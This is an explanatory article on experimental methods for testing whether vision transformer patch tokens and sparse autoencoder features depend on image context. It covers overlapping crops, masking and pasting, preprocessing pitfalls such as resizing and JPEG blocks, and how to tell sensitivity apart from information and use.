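# Testing context dependence in vision models with overlapping image pairs, and what such stability tests can show

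## What the test asks, and the parts of a vision transformer it concerns

Context dependence is how much a vision model's internal description of one small piece of an image depends on the rest of the image. Researchers can test for it by running the model on two images that have identical pixels in one region and differ elsewhere, then comparing the model's internal values within the shared region. Most of the models are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of small squares and compute a list of numbers for each square.

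*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which the answer matters. Suppose a researcher finds an internal value, or "feature", that is high on pictures of dogs, and labels it "dog". In one photograph, the feature is high on a square of the dog's flank that contains only brown fur. The label fits two different detectors. One responds to fur texture and would also respond to a fur coat. The other uses the head, legs and outline, even though its value is high on the flank. More photographs of dogs will not separate the two, since nearly every dog has both fur and an outline, but keeping the fur and changing everything around it might.

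### How a vision transformer works

A vision transformer is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training tunes these weights on a large collection of images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. The paper's smallest standard version, ViT-Base, has 86 million weights.

The model first cuts the image into equal squares called patches. An image 224 pixels wide and high, with patches 16 pixels wide, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a table of weights to get a new list of numbers (also 768 in ViT-Base, by coincidence). This list, or vector, is called the patch token, and it represents the patch in all later steps. Its entries change from step to step, but it keeps its place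 in the grid.

At this point the token depends only on the patch's pixels, not its position. The model therefore adds a positional embedding to each token, a vector learned in training for that patch's grid cell. Embeddings tied to a cell are called absolute. DINO and DINOv2 use learned absolute embeddings, according to *What DINO saw* (2026), whereas the newer DINOv3 uses rotary ones. A rotary embedding rotates some of the vectors that the model compares in the next step, rather than adding to the token. The angle grows with position, so position affects the comparison only through the offset between the two patches.

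That next step is self-attention, and it is where context comes in. From every token the model computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the keys of all the tokens and turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √D )

Here D is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. The update for token *i* is the weighted sum of all the value vectors, A(i, 1)·v(1) + A(i, 2)·v(2) + …. The model runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (twelve in ViT-Base) and adds their combined result to the token's existing vector. A small network then transforms each token separately. Attention and this network together make one layer, and ViT-Base has twelve layers in sequence.

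Attention is the only part of the model that passes information between tokens. Before the first layer, the token on the dog's flank holds nothing about the dog's head, but after one layer it may. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head's weights reach. They found that some heads already spread over most of the image in the lowest layers while others stay local, and that the distance grows with depth. Tokens in an early layer are therefore not necessarily local. Each layer also adds to the token instead of replacing it, so information from the patch's own pixels may well survive to the last layer.

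The model also has a CLS token (for "classification"), which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and becomes a summary of the image by collecting information from the patch tokens through attention. In the original design, the model computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so patch tokens influence the answer only through the information the CLS token has collected from them.

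Two models recur in this literature, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million captioned pictures to match captions to pictures. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without captions or labels. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained one copy of the network to match the output of another copy, both when the two saw different crops of the same image and for patches hidden from the first copy. *DINOv3* (2025) describes its successor.

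The two training methods give some reason to expect patch tokens to hold context. CLIP's training score depends on a single vector for the whole picture, so no part of it pushes a patch token to describe its own patch. DINOv2 gives a stronger reason, because it hides some patches during training and the network can fill them in only from what surrounds them. How much context a given token holds still has to be measured.

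### Features, outliers and registers

A single entry of a token seldom stands for anything a person could name. Researchers therefore often translate tokens into another form with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that they train on the tokens of a finished model. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns the token *t* into a far longer list of coefficients,

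a = ReLU( W·(t − b) + b′ )

where W, b and b′ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the token as a sum, a(1)·d(1) + a(2)·d(2) + … + b, in which each d is one vector from a learned dictionary. Training makes the rebuilt token resemble the original while keeping most coefficients at zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its coefficient is the feature's activation on that token. For the CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, Ro and colleagues use a dictionary of 24,576 features, of which about thirty are active on a typical token.

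Every patch token gets its own coefficients, so a feature has one activation per patch. Laid out on the grid, these activations form the feature's activation map, a coarse heat map over the image. To name a feature, researchers collect the images on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. In this way, Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that is active on the Brazilian flag, on views of Rio de Janeiro and on the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina.

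The map shows where a feature is active, but the visual evidence for the feature may lie elsewhere in the image, because attention has moved information between patches over many layers before the SAE receives the token. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, nevertheless treats active patches as that evidence. The SAE's encoder processes one token at a time, although Ro and colleagues' variant applies a shared cut-off by keeping only the largest activations in a batch of tokens. Context can therefore reach a feature only through the token.

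*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cautions that an SAE supplies one sparse dictionary that reconstructs the tokens well, but its training does not show that this is the only dictionary that would. A result about the "dog" feature is therefore first a result about one entry in one SAE's dictionary, whereas the tokens belong to the model itself.

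In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model are roughly ten times as long as the rest. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) These outlier tokens usually sit on plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Researchers choose the length threshold for outliers by eye for each model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, while Ro and colleagues use 60 for the smallest of their CLIP models and 100 for the two larger ones. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found outliers in small models too. They also found patch tokens that receive much of the CLS token's attention without being unusually long, which earlier work had grouped with outliers.

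To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues proposed register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that are added to the input, correspond to no patch, and are discarded at the end. In models trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. Registers remain in use, for example in DINOv3 (*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Jiang, Dravid and colleagues showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) that a register can also be added to a trained model without retraining, by redirecting the output of the few neurons that produce the outliers into it.

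Researchers disagree about what outlier tokens contain. Darcet and colleagues interpreted them as storing information about the whole image, while *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes them as carrying texture and background, so it is safer to define them by their length alone.

### Holding the pixels fixed

Once training is over, the weights stay the same, and everything that can still affect a patch token lies in the input image. It divides into three parts. Write

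t = F(x, p, c)

where *x* is the patch's own pixels, *p* its position in the grid, and *c* its context, meaning all the other patches and where they lie. F stands for the whole computation up to the layer under study, so there is a different F for each layer. Before the first layer, *c* has no effect at all, and in a model with absolute embeddings the token is just a weighted copy of *x* plus the vector for *p*. From the first attention step on, all three can matter. The activation of an SAE feature is computed from *t* and so is a function of the same three inputs.

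In the ideal test, the experimenter keeps *x* and *p* fixed, replaces *c* with another context *c′*, and measures the distance between F(x, p, c) and F(x, p, c′). Rounding aside, a trained model gives the same numbers each time it runs on the same image, so any distance above zero comes from the change of context. The test also rules out hidden common causes, which could confound a comparison of photographs that merely happened to contain similar patches of fur.

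Practical tests differ from this in two ways. First, the shared region usually contains many patches rather than one. These patches are context for one another, so that part of *c* stays fixed while only the part outside the region varies. Second, and more seriously, if the two images are crops of one photograph, as in the Shifted Context Crop of Ro and colleagues, the shared region occupies different grid cells in each. The test then compares F(x, p, c) with F(x, p′, c′), and a difference may come from position, context or both.

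A clear difference in a single pair proves that the changed inputs can affect the token, but the absence of a difference proves only that this particular change did not affect it. *c* ranges over every possible way of completing the picture, and a pair samples only two of them. For the patch of fur, replacing the lawn behind the dog with a beach barely tests whether the feature draws on the whole animal, because the animal is still there. The change has to remove what the rival explanation relies on. The size of a difference also depends on how it is measured. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts dependence on measurement ahead of its other principles for drawing conclusions about a network's inner workings.

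### Three meanings of "context-dependent"

Calling a token or a feature context-dependent may mean that its value changes when the context changes (sensitivity), that it carries information about the context (information), or that the model uses that information to produce its output (use). The overlapping-image test measures sensitivity, and much of the trouble in interpreting its results comes from treating them as evidence of information or use.

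Sensitivity means that F(x, p, c) and F(x, p, c′) differ for at least some pair of contexts. Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the image, such as whether it contains a dog, from the token. Either sensitivity or information can occur without the other.

A token that depends on *x* alone, such as a pure fur detector, can still carry information about the context. Fur is usually attached to an animal, so a probe could often correctly predict "dog in the picture" from this token, even though nothing outside the patch affects it. A probe's success on ordinary photographs therefore cannot settle the question about the flank. To settle it, the probe would have to succeed on images where the fur is the same but the surroundings differ.

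The opposite case depends on how strictly one defines "information". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what "representation" means across several disciplines, describes a minimal sense in which a state carries information about anything it statistically depends on. In that sense, a token that changes with *c* carries information about *c* almost automatically. But the changes may be so irregular from image to image that no reasonable probe could recover a fact of interest from them. To make a substantive claim about information, one has to specify which fact about the context the token carries, and in what form.

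An overlapping pair does not show whether the model uses the information a token holds. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient form and still play no part in what the system does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives one way this can happen, when information is left over from earlier processing and no later step uses it. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need, which helps separate these cases. A successful probe establishes an association. An overlapping pair is stronger evidence because it is an intervention, but the experimenter intervenes on the image and observes the token. To show use, the experimenter would have to intervene on the token and observe the output.

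Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes on a white background. One of their comparisons happens to be an ideal overlapping pair. The first image contains a small square and a rectangle, and the second contains only the square, in the same place. For the square's token, *x* and *p* are identical and only *c* differs. Huang and Chang copied that token, at a chosen layer, from the run on the first image into the run on the second, then let the model finish. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, so the token had changed with its context and the model used the change. Yet probes on object tokens from the same layers recovered the count poorly.

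In the final layers they found the reverse. Probes could recover the count from the object tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer. The pattern held across twenty image pairs, though all were artificial and were tested on a single small model. The architecture partly explains this result, because the answer comes from the CLS token, and patch tokens cannot affect that token after the last attention step.

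The same is true of any patch token taken from the end of such a model, and Ro and colleagues take their CLIP tokens from the final layer. For features found there, "use" has to mean use by another program that takes the patch tokens as input, such as one that marks which pixels belong to the dog. It can hardly mean use in CLIP's own image-level output.

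## Cutting two overlapping images from one picture

CLIP takes images of one fixed size, so a window of that size can't be shifted within a normal input. The Shifted Context Crop (SCC) of Ro and colleagues therefore resizes the photograph to slightly more than the normal input size and cuts two normal-sized windows from it, one a little below and to the right of the other. The pixels are the same where the windows overlap.

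### The algorithm and its arithmetic

Suppose the model divides its input into a p by p grid of patches, each n pixels wide. The shifting factor s is the number of patches between the two windows along each axis. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Resize the photograph to a square (p + s)·n pixels a side.
2. Cut the first crop, p·n pixels a side, with its top left corner at pixel (0, 0).
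3. Cut the second crop, of the same size, with its top left corner at pixel (s·n, s·n).
4. Match the patch in row r and column c of the second crop to the patch in row r + s and column c + s of the first, for all r and c from 0 to p − s − 1.

CLIP-B/16, the smallest of the three CLIP models in the study, has a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches. With s = 1, the resized photograph is 15 × 16 = 240 pixels wide. The first crop covers pixels 0 to 223 in each direction and the second covers pixels 16 to 239, so patch (0, 0) of the second crop covers the same pixels as patch (1, 1) of the first. The crops share a square of 13 by 13 patches, or 169 of the 196 in each. The 27 unshared patches are the top row and left column in the first crop, and the bottom row and right column in the second.

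A comment in the published algorithm describes the resizing as adding a border of s patches "on all sides", but the formula next to it adds only s patches per axis, half as many. A border on all sides would need (p + 2s)·n pixels, or 256 instead of 240. With the printed crop positions, the bottom row and right column of patches would then fall outside both crops. The formula fits the rest of the method better, because it makes the second crop end exactly at the photograph's far corner. Both versions give 169 shared patches, but they magnify the photograph by different amounts, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which one to follow.

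The first step also squeezes any photograph that isn't square. This distorts both crops alike, so it doesn't harm the comparison. CLIP's usual preprocessing instead scales the picture and then cuts a square from its centre, as in the copy of that code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.afineclip_model*.

The two larger CLIP models have 14-pixel patches. For CLIP-L/14, with a 16 by 16 grid, the photograph becomes 238 pixels wide and the crops share 225 of 256 patches. CLIP-L/14-336px takes 336-pixel images in a 24 by 24 grid. Its photograph becomes 350 pixels wide, and the crops share 529 of 576 patches. In general the number is (p − s)², which falls quickly as s grows:

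| Shifting factor s | CLIP-B/16, shared of 196 | CLIP-L/14, shared of 256 | CLIP-L/14-336px, shared of 576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 (86%) | 225 (88%) | 529 (92%) |
| 2 | 144 (73%) | 196 (77%) | 484 (84%) |
| 3 | 121 (62%) | 169 (66%) | 441 (77%) |
| 4 | 100 (51%) | 144 (56%) | 400 (69%) |
| 5 | 81 (41%) | 121 (47%) | 361 (63%) |
| 6 | 64 (33%) | 100 (39%) | 324 (56%) |

Ro and colleagues use s = 1 in their main experiments to keep the shared region as large as possible. They try values up to 6 only on CLIP-L/14-336px, which has the most patches to spare.

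A larger s replaces more context, but it also moves every shared patch further across the grid, leaves fewer patches to compare, and changes what each patch contains. At s = 6 the photograph for CLIP-L/14-336px is 420 pixels wide instead of 350, so everything in it is a fifth larger and each patch covers less of the dog. The shared pixels still match within any one pair, but comparing results across values of s means comparing different pixels as well as different shifts.

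### Keeping the shared pixels identical

The comparison works only if each shared patch reaches the model as exactly the same numbers in both images. Ordinary image handling can make these numbers differ, often without any error message.

Resizing has to come before cropping, because resizing the crops separately makes the pixels they share differ. For CLIP-B/16, the displacement should be a fifteenth of the picture's width. In an original photograph 500 pixels wide, that is 33⅓ pixels, which rounds to 33 and leaves crops 467 pixels wide. Shrinking each crop to 224 pixels makes the displacement 33 × 224 / 467, or about 15.8 pixels instead of 16. The software therefore interpolates the shared pixels at slightly different points in the two crops, and hardly any will match exactly. Even if the displacement were exactly 16 pixels, the pixels along a crop's edge would differ, because interpolation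 blends each pixel with its neighbours and some of those are missing at the edge.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Learning to Look*. They took a model that answers questions about pictures and trained it to report which part of a picture it had received. To make every patch of a crop match the full picture exactly, they resized the full picture first, switched off all later resizing, and placed the crop's edges on the model's grid. They also discarded the smallest crops, 264 out of 46,000, because the image loader would have enlarged them.

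An unwanted second resize is easy to overlook when using standard software. The processor described in Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation resizes images as well as normalising them, and the model's default input is 224 pixels wide. Resizing doesn't change a crop that is already that width, but if the two images of a pair differ in size, resizing both to the same size will make the same fur appear at two different scales.

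Lossy compression is another risk. JPEG compresses a picture in square blocks, commonly 8 or 16 pixels wide, starting from the top left corner, so a crop saved as a JPEG file gets blocks that start from its own corner. With 16-pixel patches and s = 1, the blocks in the two crops line up, but with 14-pixel patches the same fur falls into different blocks and comes back with slightly different pixel values. Cutting the JPEG file directly can move the crop. According to Arch Linux's *JPEGTRAN(1)*, the manual for a tool that edits JPEG files without recompressing them, the upper left corner of a lossless crop must fall on a block boundary, and the tool moves it up or left without warning if it does not. If the blocks are 16 pixels wide, a crop meant to start at (14, 14) would start at (0, 0), the same place as the first crop. Keeping the crops in memory, or saving them in a lossless format such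 as PNG, avoids both problems.

Normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the model, is safe only if it treats both images alike. CLIP's code subtracts one fixed constant per colour channel and divides by another, so shared pixels stay identical. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization* instead subtracts each image's own mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the 27 patches that leave a CLIP-B/16 crop have an average brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the 27 that replace them have an average of 100, the mean of the whole crop falls by about 14, and every shared pixel becomes brighter relative to the mean. A detector that looked only at fur could then respond differently in the two images, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the difference to context.

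These faults are easy to catch by comparing each shared patch's vectors from the two runs, taken just before the model adds the positional embedding. At that point only the patch's own pixels affect its vector, so a mismatch means the pixels differed between the two images.

### Shifting by half a patch

The crops also have to be offset by a whole number of patches. If s were ½, the formulas would give CLIP-B/16 a photograph 232 pixels wide and a second crop starting at pixel (8, 8). The crops would still share a square 216 pixels wide, but no patch in one would contain the same pixels as a patch in the other. Away from the edges, each patch of the second crop would cover a quarter of each of four patches in the first.

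Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, describe this as a general weakness of vision transformers. Moving the grid by a few pixels makes the patch boundaries cut through different parts of the same picture. In the earlier formula, the patch's own pixels *x* then change along with its position and context, so the test no longer holds anything about the patch fixed.

An operation is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that cutting an image into patches to make tokens lacks this property, because the model samples the image only once per patch width. The property does hold for shifts of exactly one patch width. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) proves this for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other.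 The patches then contain the same pixels but sit in different cells. SCC relies on the same fact, except that new pixels come in at the edge.

A grid of 16-pixel patches can start at 16 × 16 = 256 places relative to the picture. Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) call these placements phases in *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, and run a model on all of them to get one token for every pixel. The phase changes unless the grid shifts by a whole number of patches.

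The phase of the patch grid affects a model's output in practice. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran models at four phases half a patch apart, mapped the outputs back to the original pixels and averaged them. With DINOv2, accuracy at matching points between photographs rose from 24.4 to 28.2 per cent. With DINOv3, the score for labelling every pixel of street scenes rose only from 52.9 to 53.5. Averaging could improve these scores only because the outputs differed between phases. But the shifts also bring in mirrored pixels at the image border, so phase is not the only thing that changes. A pair of images offset by half a patch can help study how much the placement of the grid matters, but it cannot test whether a token depends on context while its own patch stays the same.

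### Comparing a crop with the full image

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, cut only one crop and compare it with the whole picture to see how much the tokens of background patches depend on nearby objects. DINOv2 accepts inputs of different sizes, so the full image and the crop can both go through the model at the same scale.

Kumar and Jain resize each photograph to 448 pixels a side, which gives a 32 by 32 grid of 14-pixel patches. From this full image they cut a crop 280 pixels a side, or 20 by 20 patches. The crop's top left corner lies at a random multiple of 14 pixels, from 0 to 168, along each axis, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible positions. Because the crop always starts on a patch boundary, each of its 400 patches has an exact counterpart in the full image. For example, if the crop starts at pixel (84, 84), its patch (0, 0) is patch (6, 6) of the full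 image. They take four crops from each of 900 photographs, which gives about 1.4 million patch comparisons.

Kumar and Jain's crop changes far more context than a one-patch shift. In CLIP-B/16 with s = 1, the shift replaces 27 of the 195 other patches around a shared patch (14%). The crop removes 624 of the 1,023 other patches around a shared patch in the full image (61%) without replacing them.

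The change also happens in a different part of the picture. SCC with s = 1 always replaces a strip one patch wide at the outer edge of the photograph. A dog in the middle stays whole in both crops, so the pair can hardly separate a fur detector from a whole-dog detector. A 20 by 20 crop can include the flank and leave out the head, which tests the two explanations far more directly. But the crop is placed at random and will often contain the whole dog or miss it altogether. The width of the missing part varies too. A crop from the exact centre loses six patches on every side, while one from the top left corner loses twelve on the right and twelve at the bottom.

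Removing patches also increases the attention each remaining token gets, because each token's attention weights sum to one over all the tokens present. If every token matched equally well, each would get a weight of about 1/1,025 in the full image (counting the CLS token) and 1/401 in the crop, about two and a half times as much, even if the missing patches showed only blank sky. When Kubaty and colleagues gave an image classifier a token for every pixel, 50,176 instead of 196, its accuracy fell from 79.9 to 70.0 per cent. A correction that restored the CLS token's usual share of attention brought it back to 80.0. They changed the number of tokens by a factor a hundred times larger than Kumar and Jain did, so the effect on a crop may be much smaller. SCC avoids the problem because both of its crops have the same number of patches.

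### Near neighbours and distant ones

Both methods change the surroundings of some shared patches more than others. In CLIP-B/16 with s = 1, the patch at the top left corner of the shared region is patch (1, 1) in the first crop, where it has eight neighbours. In the second crop it is patch (0, 0), in the corner of the image, and keeps only three of those neighbours. The patch at the opposite corner of the shared region has three neighbours in the first crop and eight in the second.

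The patch at the centre of the shared area is at (7, 7) in the first crop and (6, 6) in the second. The nearest change to its surroundings is seven patches away, or 112 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Of the 169 shared patches, 48 have at least one immediate neighbour that is in only one of the crops, and the other 121 have the same immediate neighbours in both.

A small, scattered difference between the two runs could therefore mean that tokens depend on their close surroundings, and that the change affected only the patches near the border. A difference at the centre must come from more distant surroundings or from the change in position.

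With a larger s, the change reaches further into the shared region. At s = 6, that region is only 8 patches wide in CLIP-B/16, and none of its patches is more than four patches from a change. In a 20 by 20 crop taken from the middle of the full image, the 76 patches along the border lose close neighbours, while the most central patches keep everything within nine patches. Unlike in SCC, no patch gains a neighbour. Comparing only patches at the same distance from the crop's border would remove much of this unevenness but leave fewer patches to compare.

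### What differs between the two images

The two crops are meant to give the shared patches different context, but they also change the patches' grid positions. In SCC every shared patch sits s rows higher and s columns further left in the second crop, so a model with absolute embeddings adds a different positional vector to it. With rotary embeddings, the offsets between shared patches stay the same. Ro and colleagues acknowledge the change in position, but they count it among the "purely contextual factors" that their method isolates. SCC does not isolate context if position is treated as a separate factor.

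In Kumar and Jain's comparison, the positional change is less regular. A patch can move 0 to 12 cells along each axis, depending on where the crop lies. Even a patch that keeps its row and column gets a different positional vector, because DINOv2 resizes its learned table of embeddings to fit the grid, and the resized table for a 20 by 20 grid differs from the one for a 32 by 32 grid.

The distance to each border changes too. In SCC, a shared patch is s patches closer to the top and left borders in the second crop, and s patches further from the other two. Because both grids have the same size, a patch's position in the grid determines its distance to every border, so no choice of s can change one without the other. Comparing a crop with the full image partly separates the two. If the crop starts at the top left corner, each patch keeps its row and column and its distance to the top and left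 borders, while the right and bottom borders move twelve patches closer.

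## Blanking or replacing the context of a fixed region

A one-patch shift usually leaves the whole dog in view. A stronger test keeps the flank where it is and changes everything around it, which comes closer to varying the context alone. The difficulty is that whatever the experimenter puts in place of the head, legs and lawn is also a context, *c′*, and often one unlike anything in the model's training data.

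### Painting over the surroundings

The simplest edit is to paint every pixel outside the region black or grey, which leaves the region's pixels and the number and positions of the patches unchanged. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested ten models this way, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. They took photographs with a known outline for each object, painted everything outside one object grey, ran the model, and averaged the tokens inside the outline into a single vector. They then found the most similar vector among those of about 845,000 objects in unedited photographs and checked whether the two objects belonged to the same category. With the largest DINOv2 model, the match was correct for 88.2 per cent of objects when the input was the whole photograph and 59.3 per cent when it was only the object. The model therefore kept 67 per cent of its original accuracy,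 the highest share among the ten models, while the lowest was 28 per cent.

This could reflect the loss of the scene or the addition of the grey. The wrong matches suggest that the grey matters. When a DINOv2 object lost its correct match, its vector had usually moved slightly closer to objects on plain backgrounds, whatever their category, than to its own category. The most common wrong match was a kite, and kites have some of the plainest backgrounds in the collection. So grey paint acts as a plain background, a bit like an overcast sky, and a painted pair compares two contexts rather than context with no context.

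Other fills have faults too. Blurring the surroundings keeps their colours natural, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 kept 9 to 12 percentage points more of their accuracy under blur than under grey. But when Meivar and Avidan shuffled the background pixels instead, which keeps exactly the same colours but destroys the layout, the gain disappeared. The models had evidently been using the scene's coarse layout, which was still visible through the blur. People can also use blurred context. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, found that blurring the scene around an object didn't hurt recognition until the blur was quite strong.

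The shape of the blanked-out area can also mislead a model. In an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a classifier labels a flatworm a crossword puzzle after squares of the photograph are blanked out. The 2022 paper calls this missingness bias and reports that it affects vision transformers less than an older convolutional network. Tests that insert a few chosen patches into a blank image carry the same risk.

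An object's outline also cuts through patches. A square object four patches wide that sits slightly off the model's grid touches 25 patches, but only the middle nine lie wholly inside it. In the other 16, the paint changes the patch's own pixels *x* as well as its context. For an object 20 patches wide, 361 of 441 patches lie wholly inside. Meivar and Avidan found that the smallest third of objects kept only 20 per cent of full-image accuracy on average, against 80 per cent for the largest third, and mixed patches may explain part of that gap. Their averaging adds to the problem because it interpolates between neighbouring tokens, and near the outline some of those neighbours contain only paint.

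Mixed patches can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. Meivar and Avidan also left a ring of the original scene around each object and widened it in steps to 50 pixels. No model regained its full accuracy until most of the context was visible again. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, a 50-pixel ring spans nearly three of DINOv2's patches in their set-up, enough to keep paint out of every patch the object touches. More distant surroundings must therefore have contributed.

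### Removing patches instead of painting them

An experimenter can also intervene after the model has cut the image into patches, for example by replacing the embeddings of the unwanted patches with zeros or with their average. If the region follows the patch grid, this avoids painted edges inside the remaining patches. But the blank tokens still take part in attention, and such vectors may never have occurred in training. The same blank may also be closer to DINOv2's training inputs than to CLIP's, because DINOv2 was trained with some patches hidden.

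Dropping the tokens of the masked area leaves the model nothing there to attend to. If the experimenter drops them after the model has added the positional embeddings, the remaining tokens keep their original positions, which an ordinary crop would change. A convolutional network can't drop tokens this way, because it slides its filters over a continuous grid and needs a value at every pixel. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples that vision transformers still classify correctly without the masked area's tokens, while the convolutional network ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* likewise found less bias from dropping tokens than from blacking out the same pixels. The drawback, as with crops, is that each remaining token gets a larger share of the attention.

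Zhao and colleagues compared several of these methods on one model, Qwen3-VL, before giving it their own training. They hid all but a rectangular window of each picture and asked the model for the box that enclosed the visible part. The score is the area that the model's box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together, so a perfect answer scores 1. Averaged over 1,000 views, the scores were:

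| How the rest of the picture was hidden | Overlap with the visible region |
|---|---|
| Not hidden (full image) | 0.52 |
| Black paint | 0.75 |
| Grey paint | 0.77 |
| Patch embeddings set to zero | 0.58 |
| Patch embeddings set to their mean | 0.76 |
| Crop, with positions counted from the crop's corner | 0.18 |
| Crop, with positions from the full picture | 0.18 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the model uses a shortcut, boxing the main object in the picture instead of the visible area. They reject the initial impression that it knows what it can see when the rest is painted over but loses that knowledge when the image is cropped. In their examples, it boxes the most prominent person even when the whole picture is visible, and draws much the same box when grey paint or zeroed embeddings hide the surroundings. If that person fills most of the visible window, the box scores well even though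 the model was locating the person rather than the window.

The shortcut explains the full-image result well, but results on painted images also have a simpler possible explanation. The paint leaves a visible rectangle, and a model could box the part that isn't grey. Windows containing only grass or sky would help distinguish the two explanations, since they have no main object to box.

The low score for crops is close to what a model would get without any clue. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a crop, the model draws its box around the entire input. The windows measured between 15 and 80 per cent of the picture along each side. If their widths and heights were spread evenly over that range and independent of each other, the average window would cover about 23 per cent of the picture, and a model that always boxed everything would score about 0.23. Restoring the original positions did not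 change the score for crops, although it did change the vision encoder's internal output. The model, question and windows were the same throughout, so the removal method alone moved the score from 0.18 to 0.77, whichever explanation of the painted results is right. For a test of context dependence, the crop is the safer choice here because it leaves neither a painted edge nor blank tokens.

A model's training may do little to determine how it responds to a blank. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced every image token with the same placeholder vector and asked the model whether the picture contained a particular object. Qwen3-VL wrongly answered yes in 2.5 per cent of 10,752 cases. After further training on ordinary question-and-answer data, it did so in 31.2 per cent, while its rate of correct yes answers on real pictures rose only from 93.3 to 94.9 per cent. Two models can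 therefore behave alike on photographs but very differently on blanks, so a large effect of blanking may be weak evidence of how a model uses the surroundings in an ordinary picture.

### Pasting the region into another scene

Pasting the region into another photograph avoids blank areas. Zhang and colleagues built an early test set of this kind from 2,259 photographs in 55 object categories. They cut an object out of its photograph and pasted it at the same location in another photograph, which was of an object in either the same category (congruent) or a different one (incongruent). People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and typed the name of the object.

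In *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), people identified the largest objects correctly 88.7 per cent of the time in the original scene and 77.4 per cent with only the rectangle around the object. They scored 59.0 per cent in an incongruent scene and 70.7 per cent in a congruent one, so they did worse with a matching scene than with no scene. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pasting creates wrong relative sizes and unnatural edges, or loses cues specific to the original photograph. Losing those cues could remove the benefit of a scene but wouldn't by itself make people do worse than with no scene, so something about the pasted picture probably interfered with recognition.

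Smoothing the seam undermines a context test near the edge, because it changes pixels that were supposed to stay fixed. It also brought no benefit when Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) pasted objects at random places to make extra training pictures for an object detector. In *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, they tried blurring the objects' edges, blending their colours into the new scene and slightly blurring the whole picture, but no combination improved the detector.

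Dvornik and colleagues also pasted in irrelevant objects, so that a seam no longer signalled an object of interest. A context test could similarly paste the flank into *both* scenes. Both images would then have a seam, although the seams might still differ in contrast.

Bomatter and colleagues avoided pasting by rendering rooms in a three-dimensional simulator. Their 15,773 test images include mugs floating in the air, microwaves in bathrooms and objects several times their normal size. The simulator keeps the lighting and edges consistent and can change one aspect of the context at a time. But it redraws the object in each scene, so new lighting or a new viewing angle can change the object's own pixels, and the experimenter has to give up some control over *x* to get natural light.

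Meivar and Avidan checked their grey-paint result by pasting 1,208 objects into randomly chosen photographs. All ten models again found fewer correct matches. They kept between 60 and 94 per cent of their accuracy, and eight lost at least as much as they had with grey. The effect therefore doesn't depend on artificial fill. It may still depend on the seams left by pasting and on improbable scenes, since a random photograph can be an unlikely setting for the object.

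Scale matters in all these tests because enlarging a small region to fill the model's input changes the pixels in each patch. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, ran the reverse test, keeping only 20-pixel squares that were mostly background and enlarging them to at least 224 pixels. Classifiers still beat chance on six of eight collections of farm and plant images, although uneven class sizes explained some of this. Enlarging a square more than elevenfold shows whether a model can use its contents to predict a label, but not how the model treated that square within the original photograph.

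### Generating a new background

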